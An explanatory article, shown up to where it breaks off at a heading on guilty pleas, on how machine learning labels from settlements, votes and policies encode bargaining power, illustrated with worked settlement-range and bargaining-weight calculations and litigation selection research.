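# When training labels record negotiated compromises rather than correct answers

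## What training labels are and how some come to record an agreement

A training label is the answer that accompanies an example in a machine learning dataset. A photograph of a mole may be labeled "malignant", an email may be labeled "spam", and a report of a dented car door may be labeled with a repair cost in dollars. After training on enough of these pairs, a model can supply answers for new, unlabeled examples.

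In many datasets, the labels record what people agreed on or decided, although people usually talk about labels as if somebody had looked them up or measured them. Two sides may have negotiated the answer, an arbitrator may have imposed one, several raters may have voted, or a company may have written a rule. Examples include court settlements, content moderation decisions, and the human preferences behind reward models, which are scoring models used to train chatbots. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the agreement or decision. That may match the facts of the case closely or differ from them, and the direction of the difference can depend on which side was stronger.

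### How a model learns from labels, and how labels then grade it

Learning from labelled examples goes by the name of supervised learning. The dataset consists of pairs (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on up to (xₙ, yₙ), where each x is an input and each y its label. Training, as the review *Machine Learning* (2025) defines it, is a search for the function f that best captures the relation between inputs and labels. To give "best" a meaning, the designer chooses a loss function, which turns the gap between the model's output f(x) and the label y into a number. Squared error, (f(x) − y)², is a common choice. The training procedure then adjusts the model until the average loss is as small as it can get:

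(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

This average is the empirical risk. It replaces the expected loss over all the cases the model might meet, which nobody can compute. In *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, Hardt and Recht (2021) trace this substitution to an early proposal by Highleyman and date the start of machine learning as we know it to that step.

Suppose a tenant has scratched a floor. The repair would cost $500, but the landlord and tenant negotiate and settle on $300. If the dataset records y = 300, a model that outputs 500 has a squared error of 40,000, and a model that outputs 300 has an error of zero. Training therefore pushes the model towards 300, regardless of how the two people arrived at that number.

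Developers call the labels they treat as correct the ground truth, and they normally use them twice, first to train a model and then to test it. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reduces the method to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing anything on the first, and ranking models on the second. The split catches a model that has only memorised its answers. It doesn't catch a fault that appears in both sets, and most faults do, because the same process usually produced all the labels. The model that outputs $500 for the floor is therefore penalised again on the test set. Jaton, who followed a group of image-processing scientists at work for *We get the algorithms of our ground truths*, likewise found that ground-truth databases were used both to shape the algorithm and to evaluate it.

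An accuracy score thus measures how well a model fits one particular set of labels. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a project to classify the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types. The model reached 74% accuracy. The investigators then sorted the same pixels into 5 broader types, trained again, and got 92%. Which set of labels is right depends on what the map is for.

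When labels are imperfect, comparisons between models are more reliable than the models' scores. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay notes that models rank in much the same order on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as on other image datasets, including one that researchers deliberately filled with noisy web data. Researchers can therefore use imperfect labels to tell which of two models learns better, but not how often the better model is correct.

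### A measurement, a judgment or a compromise

Some labels record a measured fact, such as a positive biopsy result, which does not depend on what the patient or insurer wants. Others record one person's judgment, as when an annotator marks a restaurant review as sarcastic. A compromise label comes from bargaining, voting, averaging or a ruling after people disagree about the answer.

For the single judgment there is a tidy statistical description. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat a person's answer as a true label plus three errors:

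answer = true label + difficulty of the item + tendency of the annotator + slip of the moment

One of their examples is the claim that vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of bone fractures. An annotator with medical knowledge marks it true both times, and one without marks it false both times. That consistent difference is part of the annotator's tendency, while fatigue, which might make someone answer differently in the afternoon, is part of the slip. But the sum describes a person who answers alone, so it has no term for what each side in a negotiation stood to lose or who made the final decision.

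These categories overlap more than their definitions suggest. A pathologist has to read a biopsy slide, and Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, cite a kappa of only .25 for the grading of ovarian cancer slides. Kappa measures agreement between raters, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. A "measured" cancer grade may therefore be one doctor's opinion. Högberg and colleagues go further and argue that even instrument readings are constructions. In a catalogue of fresh impact craters on Mars, a crater counted as fresh only if the dataset also held an earlier image of the same spot without it, so some new craters were probably mislabeled.

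They're right about the craters, but that crater's label was affected by a gap in the image archive, not by someone who wanted the crater to be old and held out until the other side gave in. We should distinguish labels that depend on a contest between the people they affect from labels that depend on human choices in other ways.

### Four routes to a compromise label

Parties with something at stake can bargain. The landlord demands $500 for the floor, the tenant offers $100, and they meet at $300.

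They can also hand the question to a third party. Two neighbours each insist that the other should pay for a fallen fence, so they ask the building manager, who picks one of them to pay. The ruling does not have to fall halfway between the two positions, and the loser does not have to agree with it.

Other labels record agreement among people with no stake in the result. If three colleagues vote on whether an email was rude and two say yes, it is labelled "rude". Most language datasets that rely on crowds of paid raters work this way. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) describes the common practice of collecting several judgments for each item and reducing them to one by majority vote, averaging or adjudication, which means settling the disagreement by discussion or by a further reviewer. ImageNet was labelled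 in the same way on a very large scale. According to the textbook chapter *Datasets*, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries judged whether pictures returned by a search engine showed what had been searched for.

An institution can also settle the matter in advance with a policy. If a school counts any pupil who arrives after 9:15 as absent, a late pupil who then spends the day in class is still recorded as absent. Dataset builders often write such rules. One widely used dataset uses a field guide to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and Högberg and colleagues point out that its maker put every mushroom of unknown edibility into the poisonous class. That was a sensible precaution for people deciding what to eat, but the dataset doesn't record which mushrooms were of unknown edibility, so a model can be marked correct for calling a harmless mushroom poisonous.

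In practice the routes combine. Raters follow a policy on what to look for, they vote, and a reviewer or a paying customer overrules the vote.

### The power test

The power test separates labels that record the case from labels that record the parties. A label records the parties if it would have been different had their power changed but the case stayed the same.

Suppose the tenant is flying abroad in the morning and needs the deposit back tonight. The scratch is the same length and the repair still costs $500, but the tenant now gives up $450 to settle quickly, so the label changes even though the damage doesn't. A biopsy label doesn't depend on the patient's circumstances in this way, since a richer patient with the same tissue gets the same result.

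The source of power depends on the route. In bargaining, it is mostly the ability to wait or walk away. Before a third party, it may be a say in who decides, or the money for a better advocate. A stronger party can often produce more evidence, so "case" in the test means the underlying facts, not the file of evidence. In a vote, power comes from having more voters. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) argues that a single aggregated label favours whichever group is most numerous among the annotators. In the email example, replacing one of the three colleagues with someone blunter would change the label from rude to not rude. Under a policy, whoever writes the rule has the power.

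Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied this directly inside the labelling industry for *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*. They spent several weeks at two companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, that label images for paying clients, and they conducted 24 interviews there and elsewhere in the industry. A reviewer in Buenos Aires confirmed that the client has the final say. She also recalled a project on which she had been certain of her interpretation until the client said it was all wrong, and she then decided that she had been wrong all along.

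This shows who could change a label, but not how many labels would have been different under another client. Most annotators whom Miceli and colleagues met found the labels self-evident, so the client's authority may have made no difference on many images. The reviewer may also have been mistaken, in which case overruling them could have made the label more accurate.

The test is also hard to apply in practice because it depends on something that didn't happen, and nobody can rerun a negotiation with a richer tenant. Evidence has to come from comparing similar cases in which one side was stronger, or from comparing how different sets of raters labeled the same items. For most datasets nobody has made such a comparison, often because the records describe the case in detail but omit information about the people involved.

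### When there is a fact behind the label

Labeling the harmless mushroom poisonous is an error, because whether it makes people ill doesn't depend on what the dataset's maker decided, and someone could in principle find out. The same is true of the cost of repairing the floor. When a compromise label is about a fact of this kind, it makes sense to ask how wrong the label is.

Sometimes no label is correct until people agree on the categories. In Buenos Aires, Miceli and colleagues watched a team count vehicles in video from a petrol station for a prospective client who, unusually, had given them no categories. The team had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own class, which the footage couldn't settle. Annotators proposed classes, and once the team leader and a quality analyst had approved them, a vehicle could be labelled wrongly. The client still had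 power over these decisions without having stated any preferences, since the analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most.

Many tasks fall between the mushroom and SUV examples. Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), accepts that there is a single right answer to questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is, but objects to extending that assumption to everything else. Basile and colleagues describe a spectrum from pure objectivity to pure subjectivity, with no real task at either end. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical diagnostic for whether a set of labels behaves as though all the annotators were aiming at one shared truth or each at their own. The diagnostic needs several people's answers to the same items, so it can't be used on most settlements.

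The same label can be correct or incorrect, depending on the question. A label of $300 correctly records what the tenant paid but underestimates the damage by $200. Problems arise when someone trains a model to predict payments and then uses it to estimate damage. People still disagree about the separate question of whether an agreed answer can count as correct when there is no underlying fact.

### How the gold standard arose, and the challenge of 2015

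The phrase "ground truth" came from remote sensing, where it has been in use since the 1960s. Högberg and colleagues quote a definition of it as information from direct measurement at ground level, as opposed to the interpretation of data gathered from afar. For example, someone might walk to a field to check whether the crop was wheat.

Computer scientists adopted the phrase but did not always go and check the facts in person. By the mid-1980s, American funders had grown wary of AI research that promised more than it delivered. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at the defence research agency DARPA, responded by having a government standards institute build shared speech datasets and by grading projects on their scores. A prototype of one dataset, TIMIT, appeared in 1988 with separate training and test portions. *Datasets* quotes a later researcher's verdict that this approach made the work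 "glamour-and-deceit-proof". A public repository that David Aha, a doctoral student, opened in 1987 spread the same practice through the rest of the field. Much of this early material could reasonably be treated as having one correct answer. TIMIT's speakers read from a fixed list of sentences, so nobody had to settle by agreement which words they had said.

The habit then spread to questions about meaning, which people had to answer by reading. A set of human answers used for training and testing came to be called a gold standard. Its makers judged its quality by how often two annotators agreed, corrected for chance with a method that goes back to a 1960 paper by Cohen. They took low agreement as a sign of vague instructions or careless workers.

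Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, challenged the basis of that reasoning. They had been gathering labels to adapt IBM's Watson system to medicine, which involved asking people which relation a sentence expressed between two medical terms. One sentence reported that patients who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a certain disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect". Both readings were reasonable, and even experts couldn't say which one the sentence expressed. Aroyo and Welty concluded that such disagreement is information about the sentence, and they listed seven "myths" that had led the field to discard it. The myths included the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation, that one annotator per example is enough (often more than 90% of examples had only one), and that more detailed guidelines improve the data.

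Their case against guidelines includes an example of labelling by policy. The rules for one American language dataset told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in" the capital gets a label that locates her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree perfectly, which raises the agreement score, but the label contradicts the obvious reading of the sentence.

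They proposed "crowd truth" in place of the gold standard. About 15 workers read each sentence, and the dataset keeps the full tally of their choices. The score for a relation is the cosine between the tally and a vector for that relation alone, so it reaches 1 only if every worker chose that relation and no other. One sentence received 13 votes, all for the same relation, and scored 1. Votes on the next sentence in their table were split five ways, and it scored well below 1, a sign that developers should give it less weight in training.

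Aroyo and Welty claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, but their evidence is narrower and comes from sentences that people read for medical relations. Their finding that experts were no better than the crowd (79% accuracy against 81%) also depends heavily on one relation, "associated with", on which the experts scored 31% and the crowd 87%. The experts were more accurate on seven of the twelve relations. Some of the experts' errors came from using medical knowledge when the task was to judge the sentence. For example, they marked a causal relation between haemophilia and a joint disease because they knew it to be real, although the sentence didn't state it.

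The narrower point, that a single label can hide a real difference between readers, has lasted. The practice it criticised seems to have lasted too. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 recent papers and still finds disagreement treated as noise. Power hardly figures in the 2015 argument. Its annotators differ because language is vague or because somebody isn't paying attention, and none of them wants anything from the others. The remedy also depends on having a spread of answers to keep, such as the fifteen that fifteen raters produce. The landlord and the tenant produce only one number, and a dataset that stores only the $300 leaves out the opening demand and the tenant's flight.

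## How bargaining sets a number and what a model fitted to it learns

The tenant with a flight to catch gave up $450 because staying to argue would have cost more. Lawsuits settle for similar reasons. The alternative is a trial, and because economists can put a dollar value on a trial, they can also work out how much of a settlement depends on the claim and how much depends on who is bargaining.

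### The settlement range

Suppose a plaintiff is suing for a judgment of J = $100,000 and has a probability p = 0.6 of winning. The claim's merit is pJ, or $60,000. A trial would cost the plaintiff Cp = $20,000 in lawyers' and experts' fees and the defendant Cd = $10,000, and each side pays its own costs whoever wins.

Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, derives what each side would accept, using the example of a man who sues a car dealer after his van explodes. A plaintiff who wins at trial ends up with J − Cp, and one who loses ends up with −Cp. Weighted by their chances, these come to

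p(J − Cp) + (1 − p)(−Cp) = pJ − Cp

In the running example that is $40,000, so the plaintiff should take any offer above it. The defendant pays J + Cd after losing and Cd after winning, which averages pJ + Cd, or $70,000, and should agree to pay anything less. A settlement S is therefore possible when

pJ − Cp ≤ S ≤ pJ + Cd

This is the settlement range. Its width, $30,000, is the sum of the two sides' trial costs. The parties save that amount by staying out of court, and they bargain over how to split it. The merit of the claim determines where the range lies, but not where within it the parties will settle.

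### Nash's solution and the bargaining weight

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, found a way to pick one point without modelling the haggling. He listed conditions that a sensible agreement should meet and looked for the rule that meets them all. *Settlement* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2012), a survey of economic models of pretrial bargaining, summarises the conditions. The result shouldn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains. No other available deal should make one side better off without making the other worse off. Removing options the parties wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change the deal they choose. Two bargainers in identical positions should do equally well.

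The only rule that passes is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Here the gains are S − 40,000 for the plaintiff and 70,000 − S for the defendant. A settlement of $46,000 gives 6,000 × 24,000 = 144 million. A settlement of $55,000 gives 15,000 × 15,000 = 225 million, the largest possible product.

So bargainers of equal skill settle this claim for $55,000, which is $5,000 less than its merit. Daughety and Reinganum give the general result as merit plus (Cd − Cp)/2. The plaintiff loses half the difference in trial costs because a trial would cost the plaintiff more. Even when the parties split the difference evenly, the label reflects their trial costs as well as the claim's merit.

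Nash assumed equal skill, and the condition about identical positions is where that assumption enters. Kalai (1977), in *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining*, worked out which rules survive without it. They maximise a weighted product, in which the plaintiff's gain has the exponent a and the defendant's has 1 − a. When the parties are dividing money, the plaintiff then gets the fraction a of the saved trial costs:

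S = pJ − Cp + a(Cp + Cd)

The number a is the bargaining weight. Kalai also proved that replicating the bargainers under Nash's original rule produces the weighted rules. For example, a plaintiff negotiating against four copies of the defendant would have a weight of 0.2.

The example settles for $40,000 + 0.2 × $30,000 = $46,000 when a = 0.2, and for $64,000 when a = 0.8. The merit is $60,000 both times, so by the power test the $18,000 difference between the labels comes from the parties. The settlement equals the merit only if a = Cp/(Cp + Cd), which is two thirds here, and nothing in the bargaining makes a tend towards that value.

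### What sets the weight

The best-known answer, given by Ariel Rubinstein in 1982, is patience. In his model, the two sides take turns making offers, and each values money less the longer it takes to arrive. Suppose a dollar one round from now is worth 80 cents today to the plaintiff and 95 cents to the defendant. Let the saved trial costs total 1, and let x be the plaintiff's share when the plaintiff makes the offer and y the plaintiff's share when the defendant does.

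The defendant offers just enough to stop the plaintiff from waiting a round, so y = 0.8x. The plaintiff likewise leaves the defendant just enough, so 1 − x = 0.95(1 − y). Solving the two equations gives x = 0.05/0.24, so the plaintiff gets about 21% of the pie when proposing and about 17% when the defendant proposes. The plaintiff's share is smaller than the defendant's only because the plaintiff is in more of a hurry.

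The small advantage of going first vanishes as the rounds get shorter. The plaintiff's share then approaches

a = rd/(rp + rd)

where rp and rd are the yearly rates at which the plaintiff and the defendant discount future money. A plaintiff who is living on borrowed money at 20% and faces a company that discounts at 5% has a weight of 0.2. If the two swapped rates, the weight would be 0.8. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, put the general result as "it always pays to be more patient."

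Control over the procedure can matter even more. Daughety and Reinganum describe an inventor suing a manufacturer over a stolen design. The inventor has an even chance of winning damages of 100, and a trial would cost each side 10. The case settles for 60 if the inventor can make a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, and for 40 if the manufacturer can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The claim's merit is 50 in both versions, but *a* is 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

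Rubinstein's model doesn't fit lawsuits perfectly because both of its players lose from delay, whereas a defendant usually prefers to pay later, as Daughety and Reinganum point out. A defendant who settles early does so mostly to avoid the running cost of the dispute. That probably leaves a plaintiff who needs the money soon worse off.

Treating a trial as the starting point for the split has a subtler problem. If two equally patient people are dividing $100 and one could leave for a sure $30 elsewhere, splitting the remaining $70 equally would give that person $65. In the alternating-offers model, the person gets only $50, because nobody who can get $50 by staying would leave for $30. Binmore and colleagues show that, under pure time pressure, an outside option matters only if it beats the bargained share, and then its owner gets exactly the option's value. A somewhat stronger case might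 therefore not raise a lawsuit's settlement at all.

Trial is the natural baseline when the parties fear that talks could collapse at any moment. But because both sides face the same risk of collapse, it also moves their weights closer to equal. With discount rates of 20% and 5% and a 10% yearly rate of breakdown, their formula raises the plaintiff's weight from 0.2 to a third. The settlement equation above, with trial as the baseline and patience setting a, therefore combines two models for convenience. It's safer to read a as a summary of whatever moved the split than as a measurement of patience.

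Real people also care about fairness. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players unequal discount factors and found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. The model that fitted the data included a bias towards refusing unfair offers. Actual weights may therefore be less unequal than the difference in patience implies, although a plaintiff who needs money for rent sometimes has to accept an unfair offer.

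### What squared loss does with the labels

Now take 100 lawsuits that are identical in p, J and both trial costs. In 70 of them the plaintiff has a weight of 0.2 and settles for $46,000, and in the other 30 the plaintiff has a weight of 0.8 and settles for $64,000. The dataset describes each claim fully but leaves out a. Since the inputs are the same in every row, a model has to output the same number, c, for all of them. Its average squared error is

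0.7 × (46,000 − c)² + 0.3 × (64,000 − c)²

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives c = 0.7 × 46,000 + 0.3 × 64,000 = $51,400, which is the mean of the labels. The mean is the best constant guess for any set of labels. The average squared error of a constant guess equals the variance of the labels plus the squared distance between the guess and their mean, and the guess affects only the second term.

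When the inputs differ from case to case, the same argument applies separately to every combination of inputs. A flexible model with enough data therefore approaches the conditional mean, written E[y | x], which is the average label among cases with inputs x. For settlements it comes to

E[S | x] = pJ − Cp + E[a | x] × (Cp + Cd)

if the inputs determine everything except a. The average weight in the example is 0.38, which gives $51,400 again.

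None of the 100 plaintiffs settled for $51,400, and it is $8,600 less than the claim's merit of $60,000. Yet it gives a much lower loss, with an average squared error of about 68 million, compared with 142 million for an output of $60,000. As with the scratched floor, a model that returned the true value would score worse on both the training set and the test set.

The prediction also depends on how many weak bargainers are in the data. If 40 of the 100 plaintiffs had been weak bargainers instead of 70, the model would output $56,800 for the same claim. Changing the loss function doesn't remove this dependence. A model trained on absolute error learns the median label, which in the original 100 cases is $46,000, the amount the 70 weak bargainers received.

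One advantage of leaving *a* out is that it evens out what plaintiffs receive. If the model's output set their payments, a weak bargainer would get $5,400 more than by negotiating, and a strong one would get $12,600 less. All of them would still get less than their claims are worth.

### How proxies bring the difference back

Most datasets contain something that correlates with bargaining weight. Suppose that half of the plaintiffs live in a poor postcode, where 90% of them are weak bargainers, and the other half live in a richer one, where 50% are. That is still 70% overall. With the postcode among its inputs, the model learns a separate mean for each place:

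- poorer postcode: 0.9 × 46,000 + 0.1 × 64,000 = $47,800
- richer postcode: 0.5 × 46,000 + 0.5 × 64,000 = $55,000

Two people with the same claim now get predictions $7,200 apart. Bargaining power was not an input to the model, but training leads it to use the postcode because that cuts its average squared error from 68 million to 55 million.

Having a lawyer can be a proxy in the same way. If 80% of the strong bargainers have one and 20% of the weak do, the model predicts about $57,400 for plaintiffs with lawyers and $47,700 for those without. Each further proxy lets the model estimate *a* more closely. In the limit, it predicts $46,000 for weak bargainers and $64,000 for strong ones with no error, but these predictions still don't measure the merit of any claim.

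Developers have good reasons to include such inputs. In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on court records to forecast whether a case would end in a win, a loss or a settlement. They gave it the type of each party, such as an individual or a corporation, and the past win rates of the law firms on both sides. These inputs are useful for forecasting how a case will end, but in a model of settlement amounts they could also reveal who was able to hold out.

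Deleting the proxies doesn't fully solve the problem either. Repairs may cost more in the richer postcode, in which case the postcode is evidence about the damage as well as about the plaintiff. In a single case, a lawyer may find evidence that raises p, demand more during the talks and add to Cp. In the example, deletion can at best return everyone to $51,400, which is still $8,600 short.

### Why the labels can't separate merit from power

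One might hope that a cleverer model, or simply more data, could work backwards from settlements to what the claims were worth. The equation shows why it can't. Take a second plaintiff with the same J and the same trial costs, a weaker case with p = 0.42, and a strong bargaining weight of 0.8:

42,000 − 20,000 + 0.8 × 30,000 = $46,000

The first plaintiff got the same amount with p = 0.6 and a = 0.2. That plaintiff had a $60,000 claim and bargained badly, and the other had a $42,000 claim and bargained well, but both cases get the same label. An even split with p = 0.51 also produces that label.

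Each settlement supplies one number, but the equation has two unknowns, merit and weight. Adding more settlements doesn't help, because each brings its own pair of unknowns. If a dataset contained both of these plaintiffs and nothing to distinguish them, no training procedure could reveal that one was underpaid.

If the trial costs are known, a settlement puts limits on merit. Setting a to 0 and then to 1 in the equation shows that merit must lie between S − Cd and S + Cp. For the $46,000 label, that range is $36,000 to $66,000. The range is narrow when trials are cheap relative to the claim, so bargaining power can't distort the label much. When a trial would cost nearly as much as the claim is worth, the range is too wide to be much use.

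Narrowing them further requires information from outside the settlements. If an independent source put the merit of the first claim at $60,000, the equation would give a = (46,000 − 40,000)/30,000 = 0.2. Statistical methods for estimating bargaining weights all need some outside information of this kind. Without it, a model can predict settlements well and still be wrong about the merit of every claim.

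### When the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that both sides have the same estimate of p. But Lera and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that litigants and their lawyers tend to be self-serving and overconfident about their own cases. If the plaintiff believes p is 0.7 while the defendant still believes it is 0.6, the plaintiff's minimum rises to $50,000 and the range shrinks to $50,000 to $70,000. A plaintiff with a weight of 0.2 now gets $54,000 instead of $46,000. Greater bargaining power could have produced the same increase, and the label doesn't show which was responsible.

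Too much optimism prevents a settlement. Thompson's version of the settlement range uses a separate estimate for each side, and the range closes when the difference between the estimates, multiplied by J, exceeds the combined trial costs. In the example, it closes when the difference is more than 0.3. Daughety and Reinganum are uneasy about explaining failed talks this way, because two rational people who learned that their estimates clashed ought to revise them. But they also cite experiments that found self-serving bias, and a model in which optimism persists because it shifts the settlement range in the optimist's favour.

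The trial costs and the rule for paying them also need to stay the same. Under the English rule, where the loser pays both sides' costs, the example's range moves to $48,000–$78,000, and the weak plaintiff settles for $54,000. A model trained on American settlements would get that figure wrong, even though the claim and the parties are the same. Thompson argues that generative AI will make litigation cheaper. If both trial costs halved, the weak plaintiff would settle for $53,000 and the strong one for $62,000, so both labels would be closer to the merit. But fewer cases would settle, because a difference of just over 0.15 in the estimates would now prevent a deal.

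Some plaintiffs can't credibly threaten a trial. If J were $30,000 and everything else stayed the same, the claim would have a merit of $18,000 and a trial would cost the plaintiff $20,000. A defendant who knows this can refuse to pay anything. The recorded outcome may be zero, and a model fitted to many such outcomes would learn to value small claims at close to zero.

The last assumption is that both sides have the same information. Suppose the defendant can't tell plaintiffs with p = 0.6 from those with p = 0.42 and makes everyone the same final offer. The stronger plaintiffs will accept $40,000 or more, and the weaker ones will accept $22,000 or more. If half of the plaintiffs are strong, the defendant pays less by offering everyone $40,000 than by offering $22,000 and paying an average of $70,000 for each strong case that goes to trial. Everyone settles for $40,000, and the labels contain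 no information about which claims were stronger.

If only one plaintiff in five is strong, the calculation reverses. The defendant offers $22,000, the weak plaintiffs accept, and the strong ones go to court. Daughety and Reinganum describe settlement in general as a screen of this kind, which tends to let the less severe cases through. The model's training data therefore depends on which disputes reach trial, and here it would contain only the $42,000 claims, all labelled $22,000.

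## Court settlements and guilty pleas as labels

Court files often don't record a settlement amount, and sometimes they don't show that the parties settled at all. In many American civil suits, the parties sign a private settlement contract, the plaintiff drops the case, and the docket shows a voluntary dismissal. The docket shows the same entry when a plaintiff gives up because the claim was hopeless.

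Lera and colleagues built their forecasting model from such files and counted dismissals as losses for the plaintiff. Under that rule, a plaintiff who privately accepted $46,000 for a $60,000 claim is recorded as having lost. Recorded settlements made up 34% of their cases, while an earlier study of two federal districts found a settlement rate of about two thirds. If the higher rate applied to their sample, hidden settlements would account for roughly three quarters of the recorded losses. The higher rate probably doesn't apply, because the sample includes state courts, where many defendants never contest the claim, but the error could still be large.

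A developer who distrusts settlements might keep only the cases that a judge or jury decided, because the parties didn't negotiate those labels. But the parties did choose which disputes to settle, so the remaining cases may differ from the settled ones.

### Which disputes reach a verdict

Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) gives the best-known account of how parties choose between settling and going to trial. In a negligence suit, for example, the model places each dispute on a line according to how careless the defendant was. Plaintiffs win at trial if their cases lie beyond the point where carelessness legally becomes negligence, and lose otherwise. Both sides know where that point is, but each sees the position of the case with some random error, so each can only estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning.

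The two sides go to trial if the plaintiff is so much more optimistic than the defendant that no settlement amount is acceptable to both. In the $100,000 lawsuit with combined trial costs of $30,000, this happens when the plaintiff puts its chance of winning more than 30 percentage points higher than the defendant does. The threshold is somewhat lower if settling also costs money.

Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), show how the same disagreement about the facts can lead to either a trial or a settlement. Suppose the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly at the legal threshold for liability, giving a 50% chance of winning, and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, giving the plaintiff a 16% chance. They go to trial because their estimates differ by 34 percentage points. If both placed the case two standard deviations lower, the plaintiff would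 expect about a 2% chance of winning and the defendant would put it at 0.1%. They would still disagree about the facts as much as before, but they would settle because they agreed about the likely verdict.

Trials therefore come mostly from disputes near the mark. About half of those disputes lie on each side of it, so plaintiffs should win about half of all trials, wherever the law puts the mark. This would be a problem for anyone training a model on judgments, because the win rate would not reflect a change in the law. If a legislature made negligence much easier to prove, defendants would settle the cases they now expected to lose, trials would move to disputes near the new mark, and about half the labels would still be wins.

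The 50% prediction has held up less well than the idea that trials are unrepresentative. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that both follow from the model, but that the win rate approaches 50% only as the parties' errors approach zero, and only if both sides have the same amount at stake. Under the model, plaintiffs win fewer than half the trials when defendants have more to lose, as when a doctor accused of malpractice also has a reputation to protect.

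Real litigation is also far from that limit. Priest and Klein inferred from a trial rate of about 1% that 99% of cases settled, but they overlooked the many cases that judges end by ruling on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two thirds, and note that it is often 20% or lower in other countries. Selection is therefore only partial, and we can still learn something about the law from win rates. Consistent with this, *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory* (Waldfogel, 1995) found that plaintiffs won close to half of trials where trials were rare, but often much more or less than half where trials were common.

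The prediction also fails when one side knows more than the other. If a plaintiff who can't judge the evidence makes a single final offer, the defendants most likely to lose accept it, and those who expect to win go to court. Shavell (1996) proved that any win rate is possible in such a model. According to Gelbach (2016), the result holds generally, even when both sides' beliefs are highly accurate.

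Direct evidence is scarce because researchers can seldom examine the details of settled cases. Klerman and Lee think the best test may be a study by Studdert and Mello, who asked experts to review malpractice claims, including settled ones. Of the claims that involved a medical error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the claims without an error. If a developer started with 100 claims of each kind and kept only those that went to trial, 10 claims with errors and 23 without would remain, so the share with errors would fall from 50% to 30%.

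Selection can also work in the opposite direction. For a time in the thirteenth century, judges asked juries for a verdict even when the parties to a private prosecution had already settled. Klerman found that juries convicted 82% of the defendants who hadn't settled and 37% of those who had.

Not every study finds such differences. Helland, Klerman and Lee found that in New York City cases where lawyers worked for a share of the payout, the average settlement nearly equaled the average trial award multiplied by the chance of winning. This is the most reassuring result here for anyone who trains on settlements, but the averages could match even if weak bargainers got too little and strong ones got too much.

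A model fitted to judgments learns E[y | x, tried]. This equals E[y | x] if, among cases with the same inputs, whether a case goes to trial is unrelated to who would have won. The malpractice claims don't meet this condition unless the inputs include whether the doctor made an error, which the parties usually dispute.

### Forecasting how lawsuits end

Lera and colleagues kept settled cases in their data as a third outcome. Their random sample covered 12 states and held 102,721 civil cases, which people had brought in federal or state court from 1996 to 2022. The cases contained 835,190 filings and orders. A language model read each document and answered a fixed list of questions, including who had prevailed if the document ended the case. If several documents recorded an ending, the team discarded the case unless at least 60% of them recorded the same outcome. Plaintiffs lost 44% of the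 cases and won 22%, and the other 34% ended in a recorded settlement.

The team then made a new forecast at every filing, using only what was in the record by that point. For each forecast, they found the most similar cases that had ended before the current case began and calculated how often plaintiffs had won them. The model, a set of decision trees, used 98 inputs, including these win rates and the damages claimed, to estimate the probability of each outcome. The team trained it on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the latest 20%.

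The model's top choice was correct for 61% of the test documents, compared with 45% for always guessing settlement. When it gave a win or a loss a probability above 90%, it was right at least 95% of the time, but only one document in twenty received such a prediction. A simpler model given no information about the detailed facts, judges or law firms still reached 58%.

If the parties settled privately but the docket showed only a dismissal, the model's correct prediction of a settlement counted as a mistake.

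Settlement was most common among cases of intermediate uncertainty. Lera and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly a forecast spread its probability over the three outcomes. About a quarter of the documents with the clearest forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty, then fell to about a third for the least certain forecasts. Part of this pattern results from how uncertainty is measured, because a maximally uncertain forecast gives settlement a probability of one third, and a nearly certain forecast usually predicts a win or a loss.

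The low settlement rate among clear cases is surprising, since two sides who agree on what a court would do have little reason to pay for a trial. Lera and colleagues suggest that many of these cases were never really contested. State courts handle many routine claims, often brought by companies that file lawsuits in bulk against people without lawyers. A defendant who doesn't respond can lose by default, and the dataset records a win for the plaintiff.

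Even a judgment may not be a ruling on the facts. By the power test, a default judgment reflects the parties' resources rather than the merits if the defendant would have had a good defence with money for a lawyer. The model's most important inputs were the win rates of similar past cases, so it could give a high probability of another win to a company whose earlier defendants never turned up.

Lera and colleagues found cases with corporate parties the hardest to predict overall. One reason may be that companies that sue often can choose which disputes to pursue to judgment. These companies are also the best placed to use forecasting tools. The forecasts may be most accurate for the routine claims that companies bring against unrepresented people. If so, prediction could strengthen the side that already has the advantage. Lera and colleagues mention giving both sides the tools as one remedy.

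### How a guilty plea sets the recorded crime

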